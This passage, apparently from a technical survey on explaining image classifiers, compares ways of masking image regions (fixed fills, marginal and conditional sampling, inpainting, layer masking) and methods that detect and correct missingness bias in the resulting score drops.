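It also matters whether the noise replaces the pixel or is added to it. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) works through the linear case, where pixel i has value xᵢ and weight wᵢ. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the pixel changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever xᵢ is, so it measures the network's sensitivity to the pixel. Setting the pixel to zero instead changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, which is the pixel's contribution.

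Picard and colleagues compared 11 simple replacements, including several kinds of noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. They measured how much each one lowered the network's logits as it covered more of the image, and how far the altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. None did well on both measures, and the replacements that were better at removing information pushed the image further from the training data. When given images made entirely of each replacement, the network still predicted some class with confidence for most of them, so a patch that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence for a class.

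### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's third option, known as prediction difference analysis, avoids picking one colour by averaging over many possible contents. If c is the class and xᵢ the removed feature, the prediction without the feature is

p(c | rest) = Σ p(xᵢ | rest) · p(c | rest, xᵢ).

To marginalise over a feature, one runs the network with each value the feature could take and sums the network's output probabilities, weighting each by how likely that value is given the rest of the image.

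The weights p(xᵢ | rest) are hard to estimate, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced them with p(xᵢ), the overall frequency of each value, as though the feature were independent of everything around it. This method is called marginal sampling. Zintgraf and colleagues apply it to images by copying the patch at the same location from other photographs. The drop in score then measures the average effect of replacing the patch with one from a random picture. Each pasted patch is realistic on its own but rarely fits its surroundings; for example, a piece of sky or a car door might replace a dog's ear.

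The method compares the two predictions on a log-odds scale and calls the difference the weight of evidence:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | rest), where odds = p/(1 − p).

The weight of evidence is the drop in log-odds from the previous section, in base 2, so each unit means the odds halved. If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the weight of evidence is 3.17. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the weight of evidence was positive for the face but negative for parts of the body, which Zintgraf and colleagues attribute to the network's second choice, "white wolf". To keep the odds finite when a probability p is exactly 0 or 1, they first replace p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K is the number of classes.

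Their main change was to sample each patch conditionally, so that it fits what surrounds it. They assumed that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in an image. The procedure is:

1. Take a window of 10×10 pixels and the 14×14 patch that contains it.
2. Model patches of that size with a multivariate normal distribution, which describes each pixel by its mean and its correlations with the others.
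3. Draw 10 samples of the window's contents, given the ring of pixels around it.
4. Run the network on each filled image and average the class probabilities.
5. Calculate the weight of evidence for the window.
6. Repeat for every possible window position and average the overlaps, as in occlusion.

On a 224×224 image there are 215×215 = 46,225 positions, so taking 10 samples at each requires 462,250 runs of the network. Even on a graphics processor, one image took an average of 20 minutes with the network AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

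Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated on the object than marginal sampling did. With marginal sampling, parts of a picture of a saxophone seemed important even though they were easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. These are judgements by eye, on a small selection of images.

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, criticise how the sampler works as well as its speed. They argue that a normal distribution models natural images poorly and that a narrow ring of pixels leaves out the wider scene. They also think ten samples are too few. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more, but when Zhou and Kainz varied the number of samples, the results fluctuated strongly when there were few. They tested only one window in one image, which isn't enough to settle the question.

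Their alternative fills the window once, with the average the normal distribution predicts there. It needs one run per position instead of ten and was about ten times faster. But running the network on an average patch doesn't give the average of the network's predictions. Linear layers pass averages through unchanged, and ReLUs and max pooling nearly do if their inputs vary little. The softmax requires a further approximation, which amounts to averaging logits instead of probabilities.

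That can matter when a few samples change the prediction completely. Suppose there are two classes and the original probability is 0.99. Nine of the ten filled images also give 0.99, and the tenth gives 0.01. The average probability is 0.892, so the weight of evidence is 3.58. Averaging the logits first gives 1.33. Zhou and Kainz tested their approximation at one location in 200 images, using 500 samples for comparison, and the error was close to zero for more than half of the images. The approximation seems acceptable for most patches, but it could understate the effect of removing a patch when a rare sample reverses the prediction.

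In a later paper, *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) point out that the average can be read as the probability of the class given the rest of the image only if the samples are drawn conditional on the rest of the image and the network's probabilities are calibrated, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. On this view, using a single grey or inpainted patch lacks this justification and may be unreliable. They also prefer the difference in log₂ p to the difference in log-odds, partly because it suits their measure of interactions. This choice affects the size of the result considerably. In the example with ten samples, the difference in log₂ p is only 0.15.

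### Two pixels that always match

Conditional sampling doesn't simply make the same measurement with better pictures. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. Both are 1 in half of all images and 0 in the other half. The network's score is

f = 2·x₁,

so it ignores x₂. In the image at hand, both pixels are 1 and the score is 2.

Filling x₁ with zero lowers the score to 0, a drop of 2. Marginal sampling gives x₁ the value 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the average score is 1 and the drop is 1. Conditional sampling always gives x₁ the value 1 because x₂ is 1, so the filled image is identical to the original and the drop is 0.

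| Replacement | Drop for x₁ | Drop for x₂ | Drop for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal sampling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional sampling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A conditional drop measures only the effect of information in the feature that can't be predicted from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues intended this: to produce a large drop, a pixel has to matter for the class and also be hard to predict from its neighbours. If x₂ matched x₁ in only 90% of images, x₁ would be 1 with probability 0.9 given x₂, the average score would be 1.8, and the drop would be 0.2. The drop shrinks as the pixel becomes more predictable, even though the network uses the pixel in the same way.

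The drops in the last row of the table also don't add up, as they should in a linear model. With conditional sampling, removing either pixel alone gives a drop of 0, but removing both gives a drop of 1, because nothing is left to predict them from. The replacement value for x₁ depends on x₂, so the relation between the pixels in the data creates an interaction that the network doesn't have.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses nearly the same example to argue against conditional averages. Before either pixel is known, the expected score is 1. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises it to 2, because x₁ must then be 1 too. If x₁ is known first, learning x₂ adds nothing. The Shapley value averages these two changes over the two orders and gives x₂ a contribution of 1/2, even though the formula for the score doesn't contain x₂. With marginal averages,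 x₂ gets a contribution of 0.

### Inpainting

Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve on their normal distribution. Inpainting uses such a model, a second neural network trained to fill gaps in photographs with plausible content. The drop in score then measures the effect of replacing the region with something that could have been there.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) developed such a method, called FIDO, in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. FIDO searches for a whole region, which can be in several pieces, instead of sliding a window. One version of the search looks for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction, and the other looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when everything else is replaced.

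FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being kept. It draws random masks from those probabilities, fills the gaps with the inpainter, and measures the log-odds of the class. It then adjusts the probabilities to get a better score with a smaller region. This takes 300 rounds and about a minute per image. In the finished map, a value of 0.8 is a pixel's probability of being kept, not a drop in score. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy therefore treats FIDO as a borderline case, included for how it fills masks.

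Chang and colleagues mostly used the version that preserves the prediction. Trying to destroy the prediction produced more spurious marks on the map, probably because there are 999 other classes and a small odd pattern can raise the score of any of them. They compared six fills: the mean colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and two generative models. Maps made with the stronger generative model had the smallest share of their marked area outside the object. When used to draw a box around the object, however, these maps had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 46.7% for maps made with the nearby average. Chang and colleagues consider boxes a poor test for maps that are meant to be small.

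Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill, a ready-made inpainter, to three existing methods. In two of them, including the sliding patch, they changed only the fill. They redesigned the third, which searches for the smallest region to blur, before adding DeepFill, because adding an inpainter to the original version hadn't made its maps more accurate. A 53×53 grey patch placed entirely outside the object changed the probability of the class by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. In the bird experiment, the network recognised 8.9% of the birds after inpainting, fewer than with grey or blur. Unlike noise, inpainting therefore both removed the bird fairly well and kept the picture realistic.

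### When the inpainter puts the feature back

An inpainter works from the visible part of the image, so it may restore the feature that was removed. In the photograph of two dogs, covering the first dog's head leaves its body in view, and a good inpainter will probably paint another head on it. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car example, the inpainter completed the part of the car that the grey square had hidden. A small drop in the score in such a case means that the region was easy to predict, as with the two matching pixels.

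Picard and colleagues describe a worse case for inpainting, in which a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Covering the snow and inpainting it produces more snow, so the score barely drops even though the network relies on the snow. Inpainting over the dog also produces snow, which adds evidence for "husky" and could raise the score. They argue that inpainting is suitable only if the network doesn't depend on the background, and a measurement shouldn't have to assume that.

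Agarwal and Nguyen's results suggest that removing the whole object is a partial answer. DeepFill learned to continue a background across a gap, and it usually does so when the entire bird is missing. Agarwal and Nguyen criticise FIDO for using the same inpainter the opposite way, keeping only the bird and replacing its surroundings, because DeepFill then adds feathers and beaks to the background. In their redesigned search, the mask starts empty and grows by two pixels at a time until the probability of the class falls to chance level, so the search can't stop at a part that the inpainter keeps restoring. This helps to find the object, but it doesn't measure the drop in score for one ear or solve the problem of the snow.

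Chang and colleagues would presumably accept a small drop in score when the inpainter can restore the removed region, since they wanted to ask about plausible alternatives. They regard any explanation based on out-of-distribution inputs as unsatisfactory. When they removed random pixels from 1,000 images, generative fills kept the probability of the correct class much higher than mean colour, blur or noise did. They count this as a success because, in their view, scattered gaps shouldn't destroy the object. But the probability would also stay high if the inpainter were putting the evidence back, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

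Picard and colleagues propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the image being tested. They start from a picture with the typical frequency content of the training images and adjust it until the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The logits then come mostly from the last layer's constant terms, so the picture gives this network almost no information. This fill balanced removing information and staying near the training data better than the other fills did. However, the comparison favours it somewhat, because distance was measured in the same feature space that the method drives to zero. Replacing part of an image with this fill also still produces an unusual photograph, such as a dog with a square patch over its head.

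Newer work replaces the older inpainters with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise from it step by step. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one of them, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the regions that an attribution map ranks highest, with a text prompt for the class that the network ranked second. In principle, the prompt can keep the model from restoring the original object. But the fill now contains evidence for the second class, so the change in score combines the effect of removing one class with the effect of adding another, and doesn't isolate the effect of removal.

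Stable Diffusion can't generate some of ImageNet's finer categories, so the test leaves them out. It also handles scattered single pixels badly, so the test works with patches of 16 pixels. The test stops once half the image is covered, because beyond that point the model often adds a second object.

The approach is easier to justify when there is an obvious normal state. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that remove tumours from scans or replace lesions with healthy tissue. Without the lesion, the tissue there would be healthy, but there is no similar standard for what should replace a dog's head.

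### True to the model or true to the data

These disagreements come from the choice, described in the first section, between staying true to the model and staying true to the correlations in the data. Marginal sampling and fixed fills do the first, while conditional sampling does the second. The dispute over marginal and conditional sampling began with tabular data rather than images.

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that only the marginal version measures removal. However the features are related in the world, an algorithm's output depends only on the numbers it is given, and an experimenter can enter any combination. Setting x₂ by hand therefore gives no information about x₁, so a dropped x₁ should take values from its ordinary distribution, regardless of x₂. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values, by giving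 it more accurate conditional averages.

Frye and colleagues raise the main objection. As Chen and colleagues report it, breaking the link between features means testing the model on the impossible data points mentioned in the first section. Blücher and colleagues add that ignoring the dependence between features leaves explanations open to simple adversarial attacks, in which someone designs a model to produce misleading explanations.

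Chen and colleagues tested both versions on the two purposes they had in mind. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values in that order. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than the other ranking did. This is expected because logistic regression is a linear model, and in a linear model the marginal attribution is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the change the test makes. The experiment shows what the marginal version is for, but it isn't independent evidence that this version is better.

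For biology, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes the model had left out. They got a similar benefit by keeping the marginal ranking but switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Someone who wants to learn about the world may therefore do as well by changing the model as by changing how features are removed.

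A score drop is meant to be true to the model, and by that standard the drop of 2 for x₁ is right and the drop of 0 is misleading. But Janzing and colleagues' argument is easiest to apply to a formula such as 2·x₁, which gives a sensible answer for any input, whereas a convolutional network is unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs such as the dog with a grey square for a head.

Measuring the drop with at least two replacements, one fixed (such as a grey patch) and one conditional (such as inpainting), helps show how much the result depends on the choice. If both drops are large, the result doesn't depend much on it. If the grey patch gives a large drop and inpainting a small one, the network may use the region, but inpainting recovered its contents from the surrounding pixels. Alternatively, the grey patch itself may have disturbed the network. The two drops alone can't distinguish between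 these explanations.

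## Detecting and correcting the effect of the mask itself

A mask can lower a network's score by hiding evidence for the class, but also by adding edges and blank areas that disturb the network, an effect called missingness bias. The two effects are hard to tell apart in a single image, as the comparison between a grey patch and an inpainted one showed. Testing many images can at least show whether masking shifts the predictions in a consistent direction. If it does, one can change how the network processes the mask, retrain the network on masked images, or correct its outputs afterwards.

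### How a mask spreads through the layers

A row of eight pixels, all with the value 5, has no edges, so the filter (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, gives seven outputs of 0. If someone blacks out the two middle pixels, the row becomes 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5 and the outputs become 0, 0, −5, 0, 5, 0, 0. The 5 passes through the ReLU, so the channel now contains a strong edge that wasn't in the picture.

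In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) show the mask itself affecting ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They set a square at the centre of a dog photograph to zero at every layer, and a bright line appeared along the square's top edge in the network's early channels. They suspect that the abrupt change from picture to zeros triggers the filters that respond to edges.

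The inside of the patch doesn't stay blank either. A convolution applied to nothing but zeros outputs its bias. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's average value during training (μ), divides by its standard deviation (σ), multiplies by a learned scale (γ) and adds a learned shift (β). A zero therefore comes out as

β − γμ/σ,

which is zero only by coincidence. With μ = −2, σ = 4, γ = 1 and β = 0, a blank cell gets the value 0.5 and passes through the next ReLU unchanged.

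Later layers mix the patch with its surroundings. A 3×3 filter centred just outside the patch covers some of the patch's cells, so each layer extends the affected area by one cell on every side. After ten such layers at full resolution, a 16×16 patch affects a 36×36 area, about five times as large. Real networks downsample their feature maps, so the effect spreads faster when measured in input pixels. Global average pooling finally averages the affected and unaffected positions together.

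### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how much this matters on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them, either in random order or starting with the most or least salient. When half of the patches had been removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions had shifted towards a few unrelated classes that could describe a grid of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

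ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. Some of those patches may have mattered, since the ranking came from a gradient map, which is only a rough guide to importance. But losing a few useful patches wouldn't explain why the network labeled so many different photographs as crosswords. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels had little relation to the original ones, as measured by their closeness in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

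Other fills, including the mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, though it also removes less of the object. Very large patches also caused less bias than small ones, which is a reason to cover one large region rather than many small squares when either would answer the question.

The bias also affects methods that use many masked images. LIME, one of the most popular, masks random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which patches remain visible. A patch's weight in this model is its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masked versions of each image for each of eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. They then compared the lists of most important patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the lists agreed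 little more than random lists would.

One study compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer turns each 16×16-pixel patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position, and combines the tokens through attention. Attention works with any number of tokens, so deleting a patch only requires dropping its token. A convolution can't skip a patch because its filters slide over a complete grid.

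With dropped tokens, the transformer's predictions across images stayed spread over the classes, and its prediction for each image usually stayed the same even when large parts were missing. When a prediction did change, it moved to a related class, as when the flatworm became a sea slug. Dropping a token involves no colour, so the perfect agreement of the transformer's LIME explanations across colours proves little. Stronger evidence is that removing the patches LIME ranked highest changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing random patches did. On ResNet-50, both changed the predictions about equally fast.

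Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture, because it also showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when both were given images with blacked-out patches. But the drop in a transformer's score doesn't measure how far a convolutional network's score would fall.

### A test to run before trusting a drop

Jain and colleagues plotted how often the network predicted each class before and after masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, reduce this comparison to one number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If p_k is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class k, and q_k is the share of masked images, then

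bias = Σ q_k · ln(q_k / p_k).

The bias is zero if masking doesn't change each class's share of the predictions. Suppose there are four classes, each with 25% of the clean predictions, and masking changes the shares to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The bias is then 0.7·ln(2.8) + 3·0.1·ln(0.4) = 0.45. If the network assigned every masked image to one class, the bias would be ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for this example.

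A reasonable way to use the measure before reporting any drops is:

1. Run the network on a large set of clean images, several per class at least, and count the predicted classes.
2. Mask the same images at random positions, with the same fill, patch size and masked fraction as in the planned measurement.
3. Count the predicted classes again. Add a small constant to every count, because the formula gives infinity if a class appears only after masking.
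4. Calculate the bias and look at which classes have become more common. "Crossword puzzle" points to the mask.
5. Repeat with masks that cover only background, and compare several fills.
6. For the image of interest, measure the drops from covering background patches of the same size and shape as the feature.

Step 5 matters because the frequencies can also change for legitimate reasons. If masks often cover the tumour in a set of brain scans, the network should predict "healthy" more often. Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, and still found a shift towards "healthy", which is better evidence of bias.

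The measure can also miss effects of the mask. If masking changed half the "cat" predictions to "dog" and an equal number of "dog" predictions to "cat", the class frequencies would stay the same and the bias would be zero. Because the measure counts only the winning class, the bias would also be zero if a mask lowered the "dog" logit by 2 on every image without changing any prediction.

Step 6 addresses this problem. If covering a dog's head lowers the log-odds by 2 and covering similar areas of grass lowers them by 0.1 to 1.8, most of the drop for the head could be due to the mask. If covering the grass gives drops near zero, the drop of 2 is much more credible as the effect of removing the head. This comparison can mislead when the network relies on the background itself, for example by treating snow as evidence for a class, so it helps to try several background patches.

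### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, layer masking, comes close to dropping tokens in a convolutional network without retraining it. They carry the mask through the network alongside the image and remove the hidden area again at every layer:

1. Set the masked cells to zero, then fill in those near the edge. Each masked cell that touches the visible area gets the average of its visible neighbours. Repeat this, working inwards, until the filled border is as wide as the layer's filter.
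2. Apply the convolution or pooling layer as usual.
3. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one cell in its input window was visible.
4. At the final global average, divide by the visible fraction of the grid, so that the average covers visible cells only.

Step 1, called neighbour padding, prevents the false edges. In the row of 5s, it would change the two blacked-out pixels back to 5, so the filter would output zeros throughout. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried layer masking with zeros instead of neighbour padding. Averaged over several kinds of masks, this version had an accuracy score of 0.450, compared with 0.440 for a simple grey fill and 0.560 for the full method, so most of the benefit depends on the padding.

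The rule in step 3 keeps outputs at the edge of the mask because discarding them at every layer would soon eliminate the visible area. However, keeping them makes the hole shrink. In a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions, a hole 16 cells wide loses one cell on each side per layer and disappears after eight layers. The hole closes more slowly in ResNet-50, which adds the outputs of parallel branches, because a cell in the sum counts as visible only if it is visible in both branches. Once the hole has closed, its place holds values derived from the surroundings. The hidden pixels don't influence the result, but neighbour padding is still a kind of replacement, similar to very crude inpainting at every layer.

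The rescaling in step 4 keeps the final averages at their usual size. ResNet-50 ends with a 7×7 grid. If masking leaves 25 cells visible and a channel has the value 2 in each, a plain average over all 49 cells would be 1.02, while the rescaled average is 2.

However, the rescaling can change the score even when the mask covers only cells where a channel has no response. Suppose a channel that responds to dogs' heads has the value 7 in seven cells and 0 in the other 42, so its average is 1. Masking 21 of the 42 background cells leaves 28 cells in total, and the rescaled average rises to 1.75. If the channel has a weight of 4 in the logit for "dog", the mask raises the score by 3 points, which is a drop of −3. The effect is small when the mask covers one or two cells, but it could distort a comparison between a small feature and a large one.

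Layer masking made ResNet-50 much more robust to masked patches. It still classified over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when half of their 16×16 patches were masked at random. The table gives the average accuracy as the masked fraction goes from 0 to 100%, with 16×16 patches.

| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
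| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, removing random parts of the image did more damage than removing the most important parts first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most salient patches tend to lie next to each other, while random ones form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first does the most damage, as expected. This is stronger evidence than the higher accuracy alone, because it suggests that the prediction now depends more on the hidden content than on the mask's appearance.

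The benefit of layer masking depends on the network. On DenseNet, another convolutional network, layer masking scored 0.477 and grey fill scored 0.256 when random patches were masked, but the two tied at 0.456 on one set of irregular segments. On EfficientNet, grey fill scored higher, 0.661 to 0.561, because that network had seen grey patches during training. The bias test above can show which fill suits a given network.

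### What the outline of a mask gives away

A mask that follows an object's outline closely can reveal what the object was. If someone cuts a pair of sunglasses out of a photograph and fills the gap with black, the black shape still looks like sunglasses. The network may keep predicting "sunglasses" from the outline, which would make the measured drop in score too small.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They masked the object along its outline, then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the masked area the same but destroyed the shape. If a network uses the outline, its accuracy should be higher with the intact mask than with the rearranged one.

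On average, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, so the mask's shape helped the network least under this method. The difference between methods was especially large for "sunglasses" and "obelisk", whose outlines are distinctive and whose usual colours are close to the fill. The comparison is somewhat indirect, because moving the quarters of the mask also uncovers parts of the object. All the methods uncover the same parts, but the network may use them better under one method than another.

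The fill colour of a mask can also exaggerate the drop in score. With black masks, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, so the score for "prairie grouse" fell partly because the black fill was evidence for another class. A plain rectangle, unlike an exact outline, can cover neighbouring features, and it might itself suggest a box or a crate.

### Training on masked images

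If masked images are unfamiliar to the network, another solution is to train it on them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of each image's patches blacked out at random. The retrained network kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and LIME's rankings for it were clearly better than random ones. Retraining made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens. Remove-and-retrain, a benchmark for attribution methods, uses the same idea.

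But the result describes a different network from the one in question, as it does when retraining a classifier without one of its features. A network retrained with half of each image missing may also rely on more features, so removing any one of them would matter less than it did before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that findings about the retrained network might not hold for the original.

This objection doesn't apply if the builders train the network with masks from the start and then use it for the task, because the score drops are then measured on the model in use. Training ResNet-50 this way took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which is practical for a new project but not for someone who has access only to a finished model.

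Even then, the network adapts only to the kinds of mask included in its training. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. When they replaced random segments with grey, it scored 0.687, but with black it scored only 0.498. It still seemed to use the outline of the mask for some classes, including "sunglasses". More training wouldn't easily fix this, since the outline of a pair of sunglasses is good evidence for sunglasses.

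### Weighting by how unusual the image looks

Instead of changing the network, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, adjust each result according to how unusual the masked image is. They train a second network to compare images with the typical features of each class. From this they calculate an inlier score s, which is 1 for the original image and 0 for one that is entirely grey, with most masked images in between. For occlusion, they replace the usual drop in probability with

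adjusted drop = p(full image) − s · p(masked image).

This formula makes the drop larger when the masked image looks odd. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.9 both before and after covering a patch, and s is 0.5. The real drop is 0, but the adjusted drop is 0.45. Multiplying by s makes sense for reducing overconfident predictions on strange images, which is what Qiu and colleagues want to do. But it changes a score drop in the wrong direction, because a disturbing mask already tends to make the drop too large.

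The results for occlusion were mixed. One test deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the average remaining probability, where lower is better. With the adjustment, this average fell from 0.179 to 0.152 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but rose from 0.183 to 0.251 on the smaller VOC dataset. The adjustment did better on a modified version of the test, but that version multiplies the probabilities by the same inlier score that the adjustment uses, so it favours the adjustment. In a study with 39 people, most preferred the adjusted maps, though they saw only images on which the adjusted and original maps visibly differed.

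Using s to weight whole drops would be safer. For example, where several overlapping patches cover the same pixel, the average could give less weight to the patches that produce the strangest images. This wouldn't add anything to a drop of zero.

### Correcting the confidence

The remaining corrections leave both the image and the network alone and adjust the outputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, start from the fact that a masked network is often poorly calibrated, so its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. They prove that this directly affects measurements of which features help a network over a whole dataset. The average improvement in the network's loss (its error measure during training) from seeing a set of features is

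baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error.

The baseline bias measures how far the output on a fully masked image is from the true class frequencies. Only the middle term measures what the features contribute, so errors in the other two can make a set of features look more or less useful than it is.

The ReCalX correction divides all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one T, chosen on clean images. ReCalX instead sorts masked images into ten groups by how much of the image is missing, and chooses for each group the T that best fits the true labels. Fitting each group's T took 200 labelled images with ten masks each.

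With patches set to zero, the worst calibration error for ResNet-50 was 0.418. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 0.181 and ReCalX to 0.013. For DenseNet121, the corresponding errors were 0.377, 0.264 and 0.010. ResNet-50's calibration was worst when relatively little of the image was missing, so the problem can affect a measurement that covers a single patch as well as methods like LIME that hide half the picture.

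ReCalX divides every logit by the same number, which can't change their order. Decker and colleagues chose the method for this reason, since they want to explain the original network's predictions. But if masking makes the network classify a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, ReCalX will still output "crossword puzzle", only with less confidence. It also can't change which of two patches of the same size causes the larger logit drop, because both masked images get the same T. It is therefore useful for measuring drops in probability and for comparing masks of different sizes, but it can't remove a systematic shift towards the wrong class.

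### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, is meant to remove exactly that shift. It takes the list of logits z from a masked image and calculates new ones:

z′ = Wz + b.

W is a matrix of weights, and b is a list of constants, one per class. A positive constant for "tumour" makes that class more likely on every masked image. With W, one class's logit can also affect another's, so MCal, unlike ReCalX, can change the order of the classes.

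One finds W and b by running the network on pairs of clean and masked images and adjusting the correction until the corrected output for the masked image matches the class predicted for the clean one. This method needs no true labels or access to the network's internals. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in an inferior solution, and fitting took five seconds or less in the reported runs. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction.

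MCal was tested on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, using black patches as masks. For one of these datasets, the reported bias was 0.170 without correction and 0.0088 with MCal. A mean-colour fill reduced it only to 0.097 and temperature scaling to 0.165. Retraining gave a bias of 0.027 on the chest X-rays, 0.022 on the breast tissue and 0.0007 on the brain scans, where it was the best method.

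All the vision tests used a transformer, ViT-B16, so they don't show that MCal works on a convolutional network. The drift towards mazes in ResNet-50 may be harder to undo than a drift towards "healthy" among a handful of diagnoses. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b together have 1,001,000 numbers to fit, which makes overfitting more likely. Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only the weights that connect each class to itself, but this limits what the correction can do.

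The comparison with retraining is also uneven. MCal had 16 corrections, one for each masked fraction, while the retrained network had to handle all fractions at once. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs. A low bias score doesn't prove this on its own, since adding the right constants could restore the class frequencies while leaving individual predictions wrong. But accuracy also improved at every masked fraction, which suggests that the logits still contained useful information that the bias had obscured.

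### Could MCal erase a real drop?

Suppose a network gives a scan log-odds of 4 for "tumour". Covering any patch with black lowers the log-odds by 3, and covering the tumour lowers them by another 2. The measured drops are then 3 for a background patch and 5 for the tumour. Adding 3 to the log-odds of every masked scan corrects these drops to 0 and 2.

MCal might find a different correction, however, because its target is always the clean prediction, even when the mask has covered the tumour. In those cases, it is fitted to undo a real loss of evidence as if it were an error. The correction receives only the logits, so it can't distinguish masks that covered something important from masks that didn't.

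For example, suppose that scans with a covered tumour produce the same logits as masked scans of healthy brains. If the fitting data contain 300 covered tumours and 100 healthy brains, the best correction for those logits gives "tumour" a probability of 75%, because that was the clean prediction in 300 of the 400 cases. Yet the network found no sign of a tumour in any of the masked scans. If the clean probability was 98%, covering the tumour appears to lower it by only 23 percentage points. With 100 covered tumours and 300 healthy brains, the corrected probability would be 25% and the drop 73 points. The measured drop therefore depends on the images and masks used to fit the correction, which can make a real drop look much smaller.

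The drop in the "tumour" score usually won't vanish completely after correction. The corrected probability estimates how likely the clean prediction was to be "tumour", given the masked logits, so it stays high only if those logits still allow a good guess. This resembles conditional sampling, where the drop is small if the rest of the image makes the missing part predictable. The corrected drop is meaningful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the tumour on the original network.

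Sridhar and colleagues tested explanation quality and found that, after correction, keeping only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the original confidence, and removing those patches lowered it less. They count both results as improvements, but a correction that pulls every masked output towards the clean prediction would produce both, even if it erased real drops. The smaller drop after removal could therefore mean that the network is more robust or that the correction has hidden the loss.

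The correction would be less likely to remove real drops if it were fitted only on masks that leave the object visible. It would then mostly capture the effect of the mask rather than the loss of the object, although this requires knowing where the objects are. The corrected drop should also be calculated in log-odds, because the fitting leaves the overall level of the logits arbitrary. The correction can then be tested by covering the whole object in images not used for fitting. If the corrected score hardly falls, the correction is probably removing real drops along with the bias.

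## Removing a channel inside the network

The masks described so far all change the image. Another method leaves the image unchanged and removes a channel, the grid of numbers that one learned filter produces, partway through the network. This puts no black square in the picture, and zero is an ordinary value for a channel after a ReLU. Removing a channel shows how much the score depends on one of the patterns the network has learned to detect, rather than on one part of the picture, such as a dog's head.

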